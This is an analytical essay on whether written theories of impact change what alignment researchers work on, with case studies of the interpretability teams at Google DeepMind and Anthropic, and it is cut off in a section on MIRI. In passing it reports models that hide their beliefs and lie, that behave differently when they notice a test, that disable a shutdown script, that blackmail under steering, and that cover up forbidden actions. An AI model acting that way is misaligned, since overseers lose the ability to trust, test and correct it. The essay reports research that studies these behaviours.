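# Does writing down a theory of impact change what alignment researchers work on?

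## What a written theory of impact is and what would show that it changed a choice

A theory of impact is an account of the steps by which a piece of research should lead to a good outcome. The phrase is common in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them, because much of the work there is several steps away from the harm it should prevent. Someone who studies how a small neural network works internally might hope that the findings will apply to large ones, that a company will use them to inspect its models, and that the inspection will catch a dangerous model before release. Researchers in the field often hear that they should write down such an account. It is less clear whether doing so changes what anyone works on, partly because it is hard to decide what would count as evidence.

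Many people call a theory of impact a "theory of change", a term that comes from the evaluation of social programmes. In *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory* (1995), Weiss urged evaluators of anti-poverty initiatives to spell out the assumptions behind each programme and check where they broke down. Weiss's example was a job-training scheme, which works only if young people hear of it, sign up, keep attending, learn something employers want, get hired and stay in the job.

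Alignment researchers have used the idea of a theory of impact both loosely and strictly. Nanda's *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* collects 19 arguments for why understanding how neural networks work inside might reduce the risk from AI. *Impact stories for model internals* grew out of a 2023 workshop exercise meant to help researchers think through what they were aiming for. The most demanding version is Effective Thesis' student guide, *Theory of Change for High Impact Research*. It asks students to state the goal, the people who would have to act differently, the outputs of the thesis, and the assumptions behind every step, along with how certain they are of each.

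Some of those assumptions matter far more than others. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar calls an assumption "load-bearing" if a plan's success rests heavily on it, and "vulnerable" if events could well overturn it. In Dewar's example of planning a dinner for two, the assumption that the other person is available is always load-bearing, but it is much more vulnerable on a first date than on a spouse's birthday. For a research project, a load-bearing assumption is one whose failure would remove the reason for doing the project.

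A theory of impact is written once it is in a document that others can date and read. Writing one is different from thinking about impact and from getting a colleague's response to the document. People who recommend the practice tend to recommend all three together, so a benefit from thinking or feedback can look like a benefit from writing.

### A worked example

Suppose a small team wants to build a tool that detects when a language model is lying. Its written theory of impact has four steps. Next to each step, the team writes its best guess at the chance that the step succeeds, assuming the earlier steps succeed. The guesses are invented for this example.

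| Step | Judged chance | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| The detector catches lies by models that are following an instruction to lie | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Somebody produces trustworthy examples of models that lie without such an instruction | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| The detector works on those examples too | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| A developer runs the detector before release and holds back models that fail | 0.5 | 0.08 |

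No single row looks hopeless, yet the whole chain comes out at about one in twelve.

A team that had never listed its steps might easily leave out the row about trustworthy examples. It would go straight from lies told on instruction to the lies that matter, and arrive at 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.16, twice the figure in the table. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers currently lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and that earlier work has not always appreciated how hard such examples are to get. A model trained to give false answers may give them by reflex, or may have come to believe them. If the model believes them, a detector that stays silent is correct, but an evaluator who had labelled the answers as lies would count that as a miss.

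The row about transfer is the weakest, at 0.4. If the team could raise that row alone to 1, the product would rise from 0.08 to 0.20. A team would naturally spend its early months on the first row, but raising that row to 1 would increase the product only to 0.10.

A researcher can also test the weak row with fairly little work, by running an existing detector on models that somebody else has already trained to lie, before spending a year on a better detector. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) did roughly this at the UK AI Security Institute in *Did you lie?*. They trained 13 models to hide something, and checked in each model's written reasoning that it did hold the belief it went on to deny. They then tried four detectors, three of which use the model's internal activity or the probabilities it gives to certain answers. These three had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85 on models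 that were lying on instruction, where 0.5 is chance, but fell to between 0.50 and 0.65 on the models trained to lie. The fourth detector, another model that reads the written reasoning, still scored 0.82, though Cooney and colleagues attribute this partly to having selected models whose beliefs show in that reasoning.

Later work is not much more encouraging. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) tested six detectors on four models. With each detector set to flag only 1% of honest answers, none caught half of the lies on any model. If the invented team read these results and cut its 0.4 to 0.1, its estimate for the whole chain would fall to 0.02. It might reasonably stop, switch to building better examples, or study detectors that read a model's reasoning.

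The team need not test the weakest step first, though, if another is quicker to check. Asking two or three people at a developer whether they would ever hold back a release because of such a detector's result takes an afternoon. If they say no, the team can skip the experiment.

The team can't tell from the list whether 0.08 is good, because the table doesn't include the chances, benefits and costs of rival projects. A rival with a 0.4 chance of success and a tenth of the benefit is worth half as much in expectation (0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04), but if it also costs half as much, the two are equally good value for money. Charity Entrepreneurship, an organisation that trains charity founders, handles costs and effect sizes in a separate cost-effectiveness analysis, which takes its structure from the theory of change. Dewar similarly says that the method does not depend on how effective a plan might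 be or how likely it is to succeed.

The multiplication also treats the project as all or nothing. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a "strong hope", that detectors will support high-confidence claims about what a model believes, from a "weak hope", that they will be one useful auditing tool among several. They think the strong hope is well out of reach for current methods but the weak one remains plausible. For a team with the weak hope, poor transfer may be only a disappointment. Whether a project needs an assumption to hold therefore depends on what the team wants from it, and having to say which hope it holds may be the most useful part of writing a theory of impact.

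A more basic objection is that the best research would do badly on any such list. A reader commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post about a change of direction in Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, asks what would have happened if Newton or Darwin had tried to predict how their theories would change the world before they had the theories. The commenter claims, as a provocation, that it is nearly impossible to identify a theory of change in advance for the most important breakthroughs. If that is right, a list like the one above is a poor guide to exploratory work, and dropping a project because of it is sometimes a mistake.

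### How writing is supposed to change a choice

The case for writing rests on three premises:

1. Writing brings out an assumption that the author had not examined.
2. The author or a reader then doubts the assumption or tests it.
3. The choice of project changes as a result.

All of them have to hold in the same case, and they call for different evidence.

Supporting the premise about hidden assumptions would require lists of the assumptions the author could name before and after writing, and ideally lists from colleagues who spent the same afternoon thinking but wrote nothing. The available evidence is less systematic. Weiss reports that when practitioners have to explain the theory behind a programme "they may begin to see some of the leaps of faith" in it, and that some found the exercise as valuable to their thinking as the evaluation itself. Dewar says that a typical application of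 assumption-based planning turns up at least one or two load-bearing, vulnerable assumptions that nobody had stated, often to the planners' amazement. Both are describing their own methods and clients, so their reports should be discounted somewhat. Still, it seems plausible that people lose sight of the assumptions behind their plans. RAND's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), a summary of Dewar's book, traces many unwelcome surprises to assumptions that leaders had "forgotten" they were making.

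It is less clear that writing deserves the credit. In one of Dewar's cases, a manufacturing company's plans took for granted that the economic boom of the late 1990s would continue. Dewar and colleagues pointed this out to the head of planning, who seemed taken aback. The company already had written plans but had lacked an outsider to read them. Dewar recommends giving a fresh reader a list with the caveat "These are all the load-bearing assumptions we could think of", because the reader is then tempted to add the one that is missing. On this account, the document is useful mainly because it gives another person something to criticize.

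Evidence for the premise about doubt would show someone taking the assumption seriously, such as by lowering its probability in the next draft, criticizing it in a comment, or running an experiment to test it. People can also notice a gap and leave it alone, or fill it with a sentence that only sounds like an answer. A document full of such sentences may look more thorough than one that admits its gaps.

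The premise about choice needs the most evidence. Somebody must have done something different, and there must be reason to think they would not have done it anyway. Dewar's example of a manufacturer does not meet this standard. The company's head of planning agreed in late 2000 that it would be prudent to think through a downturn, but the market turned before the company had fully done so. A planner had come to doubt an assumption, but the plans stayed much as they were. In a military case from 1987, Dewar and colleagues found that a proposed US doctrine rested on an unstated assumption of a lasting American lead in long-range weapons, and naming the assumption led to changes in the doctrine. This case has every step from assumption to changed choice, but the account comes from Dewar, who supplied the method and concedes that the number of surprises it has prevented is difficult to measure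 directly.

Guides to theories of change usually assume that people will choose their work based on the theory they write. Effective Thesis, for example, advises students that it may be better to switch to a more reliable path if every step in their theory rests on highly uncertain assumptions. This advice is sensible, but it isn't evidence of how often students follow it.

### What counts as a changed choice

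A written theory of impact changes a choice when somebody drops, redirects or starts a project and would not have done so without the document. Redirecting a project, which founders and many researchers call a pivot, means keeping the team or the goal while changing the question or the method. Nobody can directly observe the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened if nobody had written the document, so some cases are hard to judge.

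Suppose the team from the worked example runs its detector on models trained to lie, watches it fail, drops the project, and only then writes a careful account of why the work was never likely to reduce risk. The experiment changed the choice. The account could not have, however good its reasoning, because the team wrote it afterwards. But suppose the team ran the experiment only because it had earlier written that transfer was the weakest step. Then the earlier document changed the choice by prompting the experiment, even if everyone involved remembers the experiment as what changed their minds. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what the team had written before the result came in.

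A manager might also decide to close a line of work and then ask somebody to write up the reasons. That write-up is performative because it satisfies a reader without affecting the choice. It need not be dishonest, since it may give the manager's real reasons. It can be hard to tell whether a public essay is performative. *Returning to ARC* explains a researcher's decision to lead ARC, an alignment research organisation, and pass up many other options. The decision was made before the essay appeared, so the essay cannot have caused it, though private notes might have. The essay also invites readers to apply for jobs at ARC. If a reader did so and began a new project there, the essay would have changed that reader's choice, but through being read rather than through the writer's own reflection.

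Sometimes the writer is a critic from outside. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* began as a critique of Nanda's longlist and grew into an attack on many of the field's justifications. If an interpretability researcher read it and changed projects, that would meet the definition. It would be evidence that scrutiny by others changes choices, but only weak evidence on whether researchers change course by writing down their own theories. The longlist did contribute to the critique, though, by giving the critic something definite to argue with.

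In the last awkward case, an author writes down a theory, finds a gap in it, and continues the same work for better reasons. Charity Entrepreneurship published a theory of change for its own incubation programme in 2023. While writing it, the organisation noticed that several pieces of its evidence assumed that funders make sound decisions, although weak charities can go on raising money for years. It reports that writing this down "reinforced" the importance of external evaluations it had already planned for 2024. Nothing in the account suggests that the evaluations would not have happened otherwise, so this does not count as a changed choice. This definition may seem strict, because people who understand their reasons better may also run a project better. It leaves out such improvements because people who recommend writing down a theory of impact usually claim that doing so affects which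 work gets done.

### How good the evidence is

The weakest kind of evidence is an essay that someone wrote after changing direction. The writer already knows how the change turned out, chooses which reasons to include, and often wants to persuade others to follow. Even if every sentence is accurate, the essay may not show whether the reasons came before the decision.

Testimony is a little better, because an interviewer can press for details and ask a colleague the same questions separately. But it still relies on memory, which can be poor for past plans. Golden (1992), in *The Past Is the Past or Is It*, asked chief executives to report their firms' current strategies, then asked them two years later what the strategies had been at the time of the first report. 58 percent of the later accounts disagreed with the earlier ones, which Golden had validated. Golden suspected faulty memory or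 a wish to put past behaviour in a good light. Miller, Cardinal and Glick (1997), in *Retrospective reports in organizational research*, re-examined the study and thought the situation "not so dire", provided that the measure used to collect the reports is reliable and valid. Golden (1997), in *Further remarks on retrospective accounts in organizational and strategic management research*, replied that they had not fully represented important aspects of the original research. The 58 percent figure comes from chief executives and can't be assumed to hold for alignment researchers. Still, the dispute suggests asking witnesses narrow questions, such as which experiment they cancelled and in which month, and treating "writing it down clarified my thinking" as very weak evidence.

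Documents from before and after a change avoid the problem of memory. In the most convincing single case, a team would write down in March an assumption its project depends on and what it will do if the assumption fails, see the assumption fail a test in May, and cancel the project in June. The failed test is what Dewar calls a signpost, an event or threshold that signals that an assumption has broken and the plan needs attention. If a team set a signpost in advance and then acted on it, the change is hard to explain as hindsight. But dates only establish the order of events, and the team might have run the same test and drawn the same conclusion without the document.

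A comparison group can help show how often researchers would have changed projects without writing a theory of impact. If researchers who write one change projects more often than similar researchers who do not, the writing might be the cause, but the difference might also come from who chooses to write. Someone who already doubts a project has more reason to examine it, and would have been more likely to leave it anyway.

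Random assignment deals with this by letting chance decide who writes, as in trials that taught company founders to write down a theory of their business. But such a trial measures the combined effect of everything it gave participants. If one group gets a template, a workshop and a mentor while the other gets nothing, the trial cannot separate the effect of writing from the effects of thinking or of the mentor's comments. Separating them would require a group that thinks for the same length of time without writing, and another that writes without anyone reading the result.

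Without random assignment, anyone who claims that a document caused a change of research direction has to account for what else was happening at the time.

New results are the most common rival explanation for a change in research direction. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda begins explaining the team's new direction with case studies that had influenced his thinking about how to proceed. Results like these can move a team whether or not it has written down a theory of impact. The written theory deserves some credit if it led the team to seek out the result, or if the team had recorded in it beforehand what such a result would mean.

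Faster progress in AI is a different kind of rival explanation because it affects every team at once. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives "times have changed" as the reason for the team to pivot now, and points to models that are far more capable than before. If teams that had not written a theory of impact turned in the same direction over the same months, AI progress would explain the pivot better than the written theory does.

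The effect of a written theory is hard to separate from the effect of funding, because the two tend to arrive together. Charity Entrepreneurship tells foundations to expect a clear theory of change from anyone who applies for a grant. A researcher who writes one for an application and then begins a new project may have begun it because the grant came through, or may have shaped both the project and the theory to suit the funder. Staff changes cause a similar problem. A new leader often brings a new direction and an essay explaining it, so the essay looks like the cause of a change that began with the appointment.

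All of this concerns changes that other people can see. If a researcher spends an hour on half a page, notices that the last step makes no sense and drops the idea before telling anyone, writing has changed their choice just as its advocates intend, but nobody else can find evidence of it. Arb Research, which surveys work on AI safety, uses only public information and admits that it mostly captures work that is already legible, meaning work that could be a paper. Any search for changed choices has the same bias. It will find large reversals by well-known teams that published their reasons, but miss small private ones, where writing might do the most good. It will also miss private documents that changed nothing, so nobody can work out from the public cases how often writing makes a difference.

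## Interpretability at Google DeepMind and Anthropic: what made the teams change direction

The best-documented change of direction in alignment research happened in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal workings. Researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic published their reasons for doing the work, the results that disappointed them, and their explanations of what they did next. These documents date from March 2022 to December 2026, so readers can check which came first.

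### The 2022 list and the 2023 critique

Neel Nanda posted *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* on 11 March 2022, while at Anthropic. Nanda described it as a preliminary step towards working out how the research would reduce the risk from AI, and suggested that readers rate each of its 19 arguments out of ten. A small discussion group that did this rated "a force-multiplier on alignment research" highest. The group disagreed most about another popular argument, that researchers could use interpretability to audit a finished model. One reader replied that they had long had a vague sense that interpretability should help, but had found it surprisingly hard to spell out how. This is slight evidence that spelling out a theory exposes gaps, though the reader did not mention changing any plans.

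Nothing suggests that the list led Nanda to drop anything either, and it was badly suited to that purpose because it collected reasons in favour of interpretability. If one of the 19 arguments fails, 18 remain, so the case doesn't depend on any single assumption, and no single result would give a researcher enough reason to stop. Nanda seems to have liked this. Reviewing *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* after the critique described below, Nanda thought it better to have many theories in mind than to reason backwards from "a specific and fragile theory of change". Nanda also admitted to going back and forth on whether thinking about theories of impact day to day was any better than just trying to do good science.

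Charbel-Raphaël Segerie published *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* on 17 August 2023, shortly after a listener at Segerie's talk on interpretability asked what the point of it was. Segerie mainly argued that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it, and was most confident of this for catching deceptive models. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, had ranked interpretability tools on eight levels. Only the top two would help against deception, and Segerie judged that the field had reached the second from the bottom.

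Segerie also asked Google DeepMind and OpenAI for "a written plan of what they expect to achieve". Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied in the comments, in a personal capacity. Shah saw interpretability as a bet on creating new abilities that other alignment methods could use, and gave some examples, but did not "usually try to backchain too hard" from such theories to present work. (Backchaining is reasoning backwards from a desired outcome to what to do now.) Shah was keener on trying interpretability on practical tasks, because a task "keeps you honest": someone who doesn't really understand the model will fail at it.

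Abram Demski was thinking of doing more interpretability work and read the critique to see whether it would change that plan. Demski wrote that it "mostly didn't." Demski thought much of the argument amounted to existing work being unimpressive, and that the answer was to do better work.

Segerie did change direction, and later co-founded CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety. But according to the critique, Segerie had already stopped prioritising interpretability, so the change of mind came before the critique was published, and perhaps before it was written. In a later review of the critique, Segerie was more hopeful about interpretability, mainly because of sparse autoencoders.

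### Sparse autoencoders, 2024 to March 2025

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, breaks up a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once, and is trained to rebuild the original activity from those few. If the features correspond to concepts that people can understand, researchers can use them to tell what the model is representing. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* drew wide attention to the method in October 2023, and Nanda's team at Google DeepMind spent most of 2024 on it.

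The team measured its progress by how accurately an SAE could rebuild the model's activity using a given number of active features. The scores improved. A perfect score would have been wonderful but was unrealistic, and the team could not tell what a slightly smaller error showed about what SAEs could do. Nanda later said of the first half of 2024, "I honestly don't think I learned that much".

The team then began asking what it could do with SAEs, and Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported the result in March 2025. They assumed that if SAEs would ever help with ambitious goals, such as finding out whether a model is faking its good behaviour, "they should enable us to do something new today". They looked for a task that people outside interpretability cared about and where SAEs might have an advantage, and chose detecting harmful user requests.

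The standard tool for this is a linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on the model's internal activity. The team compared ordinary probes with sparse ones that could use only one or a few SAE features. It expected the sparse probes to do better on unfamiliar prompts because they would be less able to fit accidental patterns in the training data. The team trained the probes on 4,046 examples. To test them on unfamiliar prompts, it used 3,850 examples from different datasets, including new jailbreaks (wordings that trick a model into complying) and harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous-sounding sentence in capitals.

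The ordinary probes were nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe using a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. With about 20 features, a sparse probe did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, where the team had expected it to outperform the ordinary probes. Retraining the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap. The SAEs' one success was revealing accidental formatting differences between the harmful and harmless examples. The team removed these differences before running the comparison, so the SAEs may have improved the ordinary probes' results.

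Smith and colleagues found these results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". They also relied on other projects with similar results, known flaws in SAEs, and the difficulty of finding convincing successes. One of those projects, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025), found that simple methods could match SAEs even on tasks where SAEs had first looked promising. The two studies were not fully independent, because Nanda and Rajamanoharan worked on both. However, the researchers do not seem to have been looking for a failure. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they write that "we really wanted SAEs to win!" and that early gains kept vanishing when they tried hard to find a strong rival method.

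The team stopped prioritizing basic SAE research "for the moment" but kept its broad goal. It planned to explore differences between models, models deliberately trained to deceive, and models that reason in writing before they answer. It kept SAEs as a tool and named conditions for returning to basic SAE research, such as significant progress on the core problems with SAEs.

Later evidence supports the team's doubts about its original measure. In 2026 *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* described a test of four types of SAE on artificial data with known features. Three of the four recovered only 7–9% of the true features, despite accounting for about 71% of the variation in the data.

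### The December 2025 announcement

On 1 December 2025 Nanda and seven colleagues published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The SAE decision had been about one technique, but in this post the team gave up a larger ambition, the near-complete reverse-engineering of neural networks. The team would now work directly on problems it thought had to be solved for artificial general intelligence (AGI) to go well.

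Some of its reasons concern AI progress. Models had begun to show behaviour that researchers could previously only speculate about, such as recognising that they are being tested and acting differently. Researchers had also become better at deliberately training a model to have a particular property, such as a hidden goal, so they had cases where they knew the right answer.

The team also cited the field's record. It credited interpretability with real successes, such as showing that models sometimes plan ahead, but thought these came from partial understanding, and complete understanding still looked far off. SAEs left errors that showed no sign of going away, and networks can compensate when researchers disable a part, which makes it hard to learn what the part does. The team did not rule out that more ambitious work would succeed with time. It also wrote that the strongest argument for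 the new approach was now that the approach seemed impactful.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* opens with a case from Anthropic. In tests of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misbehaviour unexpectedly fell to 0% because the model had become much better at noticing tests. Jack Lindsey's team computed the difference in the model's internal activity between two contrasting prompts and subtracted it while the model ran, a technique called steering. The model then misbehaved in about 8% of cases. SAEs did no better than this crude method, although the Google DeepMind researchers would have predicted in 2024 that SAEs would make steering easier.

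The change began before this striking case. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, half a year after the decision on SAEs. The team says its views come from many projects and don't depend on this one.

Pressure from Google could also explain the change. In the post, the team denies needing to prove itself useful to the company and points out that people outside AI companies had argued for much the same approach. The denial alone is weak evidence, but the second point is fair. Orgad, Barez and colleagues, most of whom have no connection to Google, similarly argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that the field should judge its findings by the concrete decisions they make possible.

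### How the team chooses projects now

For a focused project, the team starts with a theory of impact and derives from it a "North Star", a stepping-stone goal that would bring the world closer to being ready for AGI. Usually nobody can test the North Star directly, because it concerns future models. So the team picks a proxy task, something measurable on today's models. These are three of its examples:

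| Theory of impact | North Star | Proxy task |
|---|---|---|
| Developers need to be able to tell how well aligned future models are | Stop models acting differently when they notice a test | Suppress such behaviour in a current model |
| People need to catch an AI that is scheming against them | Identify hidden goals in powerful future systems | Give a model a known hidden goal and see whether researchers who don't know it can find it |
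| Developers should have more direct control over what a model learns from extra training | Control the training even when the data contain a misleading cue that nobody can remove | Train on data where every example has the cue, and stop the model learning it without changing the data |

The team checks a proxy task by asking whether success on it would make them believe they had made progress on the North Star. If not, they need a different task. They then try the simplest methods first. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down, researchers read the model's written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. They stated more clearly that shutdown took priority, and the model then always complied. They ended the investigation without examining the model's internals.

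While the project runs, researchers should keep asking how a method could do well on the proxy without achieving the goal. For example, a lie detector that only flags a model writing "I should lie now" would score very well on a test full of such admissions but miss strategic deception. The theory of impact usually stays the same throughout the project, so if writing it down changes anything, the effect is probably mostly on which projects researchers start.

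In exploratory projects, researchers start with a setting where useful things are likely to turn up, such as the behaviour of real frontier models, and follow their curiosity for a fixed period. The team aims for a clear signal within two weeks, and drops the direction if there are not "signs of life". Every few days the researchers should ask what the big idea is. They look only at the end for a proxy task that could confirm what they think they have found, and should move on if they can't find one. They may extend the period once, again with a fixed limit. The team accepts that some research, such as designing new model architectures, needs longer.

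In one exploratory project, Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin compared a reasoning model with its base model. The two differed mostly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back over its work. This suggested that the base model could already backtrack, but not reliably at the right points. The researchers then built a hybrid in which the base model wrote the answer and the reasoning model only determined when to backtrack. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. They came up with this test after having the idea, as the procedure allows, so a written theory of impact can't explain why a project like this began. Having to look for a test at the deadline might, however, explain why a similar project ended.

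### Whether the writing or the results came first

The dates suggest that written impact analysis did not cause the SAE decision. The 2022 list and the 2023 critique both came before the team's year of SAE work and did not prevent it. The December 2025 post appeared about eight months after the team announced the decision.

Segerie's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* may have had a delayed effect, since its central claim is close to the result of the probe experiment. But in the December post, the team thanks nine people by name for making the same points earlier and influencing its thinking, and Segerie isn't one of them. The team singles out Shah for years of conversations and for reaching many of the same views well before it did. Its account therefore gives more credit to argument with other people than to anything its members wrote for themselves.

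There is better evidence that experimental results changed the team's direction. The team reported the failed probes and the decision in the same document, and in December it wrote that without proxy tasks it would have struggled to reach such a conclusion confidently. But in the discussion of the March report, one team member described the change of mind as the sum of many things. The same person found it awkward to announce the change alongside a study that was only one factor, though "a more emotionally salient one". Team members also disagreed about how much the experiment should count.

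Results alone don't explain why the team ran that experiment, or why it treated the outcome as a failure of SAEs. SAEs were improving by the measure the team used in early 2024. They began to look bad once the team decided that SAEs had to beat simpler tools at something useful.

Other researchers were free to reject that standard. Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, replied that the experiment did not test the main claims about SAEs, because even an SAE that perfectly separated a model's activity into understandable concepts might not yield probes that work better on unfamiliar prompts. Marks therefore took the result to show a limit of interpretability in general, in a setting where there had never been a strong reason to expect it to help.

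The disagreement came partly from different theories of impact. Marks granted that people who had hoped for a complete and accurate inventory of everything in a model probably had to revise their views a lot, but Marks had never relied on getting one. Marks put only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability on discovering problems that nobody had anticipated, and more on controlling unwanted parts of a model's thinking when no data exist that isolate them. In one experiment, Marks and colleagues had stopped a classifier from relying on gender without using data labelled for gender. On that theory, a good test of SAEs would withhold the data that an ordinary probe needs. Another researcher in the discussion doubted that the problem would arise much in practice, since a developer could put the same effort into creating the data.

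The team's goals probably decided which experiments it ran and which outcomes counted as failures, and the results then led it to change direction. If so, theories of impact played a real role, but the case does not show that writing them down mattered. The assumption that SAEs should already be useful for something appears in print only alongside the result that undermined it, and no public document from before the experiment states what score would have made the team stop. The closest is Shah's comment that tasks keep researchers honest, made well over a year before the March report, which Shah co-wrote. But the comment states a standard for good research, and in it Shah explicitly declined to reason backwards from a theory of impact.

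The Google DeepMind team's remarks about its current work also support having a goal in mind, which does not require a document. When the team looked through records of Gemini 3 Pro's training, it found the work "much less productive" until it had settled on a North Star. In its post, the team tells researchers to begin by asking themselves what their North Star is, and to talk at the deadline to somebody outside the project, but it does not require a written answer before they start. The team says it would follow roughly the same approach even if it had goals other than making AGI go well.

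If a team judges failure by its goals, a badly chosen goal can make it abandon good work. Yogesh argues in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* that once researchers measure progress by task performance, they pursue performance at the expense of understanding. The team answers that a proxy task can itself test understanding, as when researchers have to find a hidden goal. This seems right for some questions, but it is less reassuring for kinds of understanding that nobody yet knows how to test.

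### Anthropic's change of direction

Lindsey's team, which had five people in December 2025, worked quite differently. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which contrasts the two approaches with Lindsey's help, the team takes an interesting question and tries all kinds of tools until it understands what is going on. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not very helpful during the research, and is wary of focusing on them too much.

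One project began with the question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character that a chatbot plays. Its researchers spent a month or two without a clear goal before finding a direction in the model's activity that seemed to represent that character. They came up with a measurable task only after this finding. The task was to test whether strengthening the direction would make the model harder to jailbreak. The post concedes that the project might have made no progress if they had tried to devise proxy tasks at the start.

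Google DeepMind's post uses the steering of Sonnet 4.5 as its worked example of a focused project, starting with a theory of change and moving down to a proxy task. Later, the post explains that the work started from curiosity about how the model would behave if steering made it believe it was in real use. The model then turned out to blackmail people more often in tests. The chain from theory to task is a reconstruction, and it is convincing enough that anyone who read only the worked example would conclude that a theory of impact had produced the project.

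The Google DeepMind researchers think this freedom works for Lindsey's team because it has unusually good research taste and is among the first to look inside new frontier models, where there is a lot left to find. They don't expect most of their readers to be in that position.

A year later, Anthropic announced its own shift in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published on 3 December. Lindsey describes the interpretability team's historical aim as fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. Over the previous year, the team had moved substantially towards research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards new ways of describing how models think.

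Lindsey begins with present needs. Developers have relied on reading models' written reasoning, but the newest models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at reasoning this way than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less informative for monitoring than an earlier model's. Models had also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Somebody had to find out why, and the team had put significant effort into doing so.

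Here too the document came after the change, so it can't have been the cause. Private planning documents may have contributed, but there is no public evidence that they did. The team would have had the same reasons to change, concerning monitoring and misbehaviour, whether or not anyone had written down a theory of impact.

Two teams with such different habits shifted their aim from complete understanding towards near-term usefulness within about two years. That makes AI progress a more likely common cause than any particular way of planning. The evidence would be stronger if the teams were independent, but Lindsey commented on a draft of Google DeepMind's post and is among the nine people thanked in it for their influence. Anthropic's researchers may have changed direction partly because they found their colleagues' published argument convincing.

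### The objection from unforeseeable discoveries

Commenting on *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, alignment researcher Richard Ngo called the critique "the wrong type of reasoning to do about novel scientific research". He argued that nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before knowing what it was, and that Galileo would have struggled to justify astronomy by its practical benefits. Ngo thought that alignment researchers spend too much time reasoning backwards from outcomes and too little looking for questions where they can get useful feedback now.

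The comment about Newton and Darwin on the December 2025 post is apparently also Ngo's, since others in the thread address its author as Richard. The commenter also worries that researchers who consider only plans that could work within ten years will feel a scarcity and tension that is bad for science. Ngo later clarified his complaint, saying that work needs to aim at something principled to be reliably good and that engineering fixes help only if people get lucky. He did not mean that everyone must understand intelligence from first principles or die.

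A commenter named in the thread as Rohin, apparently Rohin Shah, replied that the "vast, vast majority of progress in the world" is incremental. On this view, monitoring models' written reasoning or limiting what untrusted models can do might each be enough to prevent a catastrophe, even if neither solves alignment. This is a good reason not to dismiss incremental work, but it doesn't quite answer Ngo, because a few unforeseeable discoveries could still matter more than all the incremental progress combined.

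In its own reply, the team says that the objection "might be true", and that its members disagree about how much weight to give it. But it expects researchers to do too much curiosity-driven work anyway, because many of them enjoy it, so it thinks the next researcher should probably become more pragmatic. This reply depends on whether ambitious reverse-engineering in particular is overcrowded, which nobody has established. When asked, the team finds it "pretty hard to tell".

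Both sides agree that part of the field should keep following its curiosity. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* makes the related point that even people who would rather improve AI systems than stop to understand them should hope that someone else is trying to understand them. The two sides disagree about how much of the field should be driven by curiosity, and about whether a researcher who writes down a theory of impact can still do that kind of work well.

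Somebody could compare the 19 arguments in the 2022 list with what developers actually used interpretability for by the end of 2026. If the list includes most of the important uses, then those uses were foreseeable. At least one suggestion made outside the list has proved right. In replying to Segerie, Shah suggested that interpretability could help explain the cause of a "warning shot", and Anthropic's team now investigates real incidents of that kind. But people who list many possible uses will get some right by luck, so a fair count would have to include the suggestions that came to nothing. It would also have to include the important uses that nobody listed.

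Knowing what happens to ideas that people drop would help more. A team that limits exploration to two weeks could keep a dated record of every direction it abandons and why. If other researchers later made important discoveries in those directions, that would support Ngo. If almost nothing came of them, the deadlines would seem to prevent months of wasted work while losing little. Comparing only famous successes would be misleading because it leaves out the many curiosity-driven projects that found nothing.

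Even a perfect record would not settle all of the disagreement, because some of it depends on how much time is left before AGI. The team thinks AGI is likely enough within two to five years that it particularly values work that would be useful by then. For someone who shares that expectation, a discovery that takes thirty years to become useful has little value for this purpose, however profound it is. The team would still want quick feedback if AGI were twenty years away, because it thinks long-term progress usually breaks down into shorter steps. But Ngo's examples suggest that the most important steps may not look like progress towards anything when people take them.

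## Other alignment agendas that were dropped, redirected, started or kept

Alignment organisations outside the big AI companies have also changed direction. Three of them, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Ought and Redwood Research, made six changes between 2018 and 2023 that are publicly documented well enough to examine. For each change, it helps to know what the organisation had written beforehand, when it changed course, what reason it gave, and what else was going on.

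### MIRI gives up its main research programme

In 2017, the nonprofit MIRI began a new line of research. Its staff explained their reasoning in the *2018 Update* (2018), published under the name of Nate Soares, who ran the institute. Modern AI systems are made by gradient descent, a procedure that adjusts a neural network's numbers bit by bit until the network performs well. MIRI expected such systems to be too opaque to align, so it looked for new foundations that people could understand from the start.

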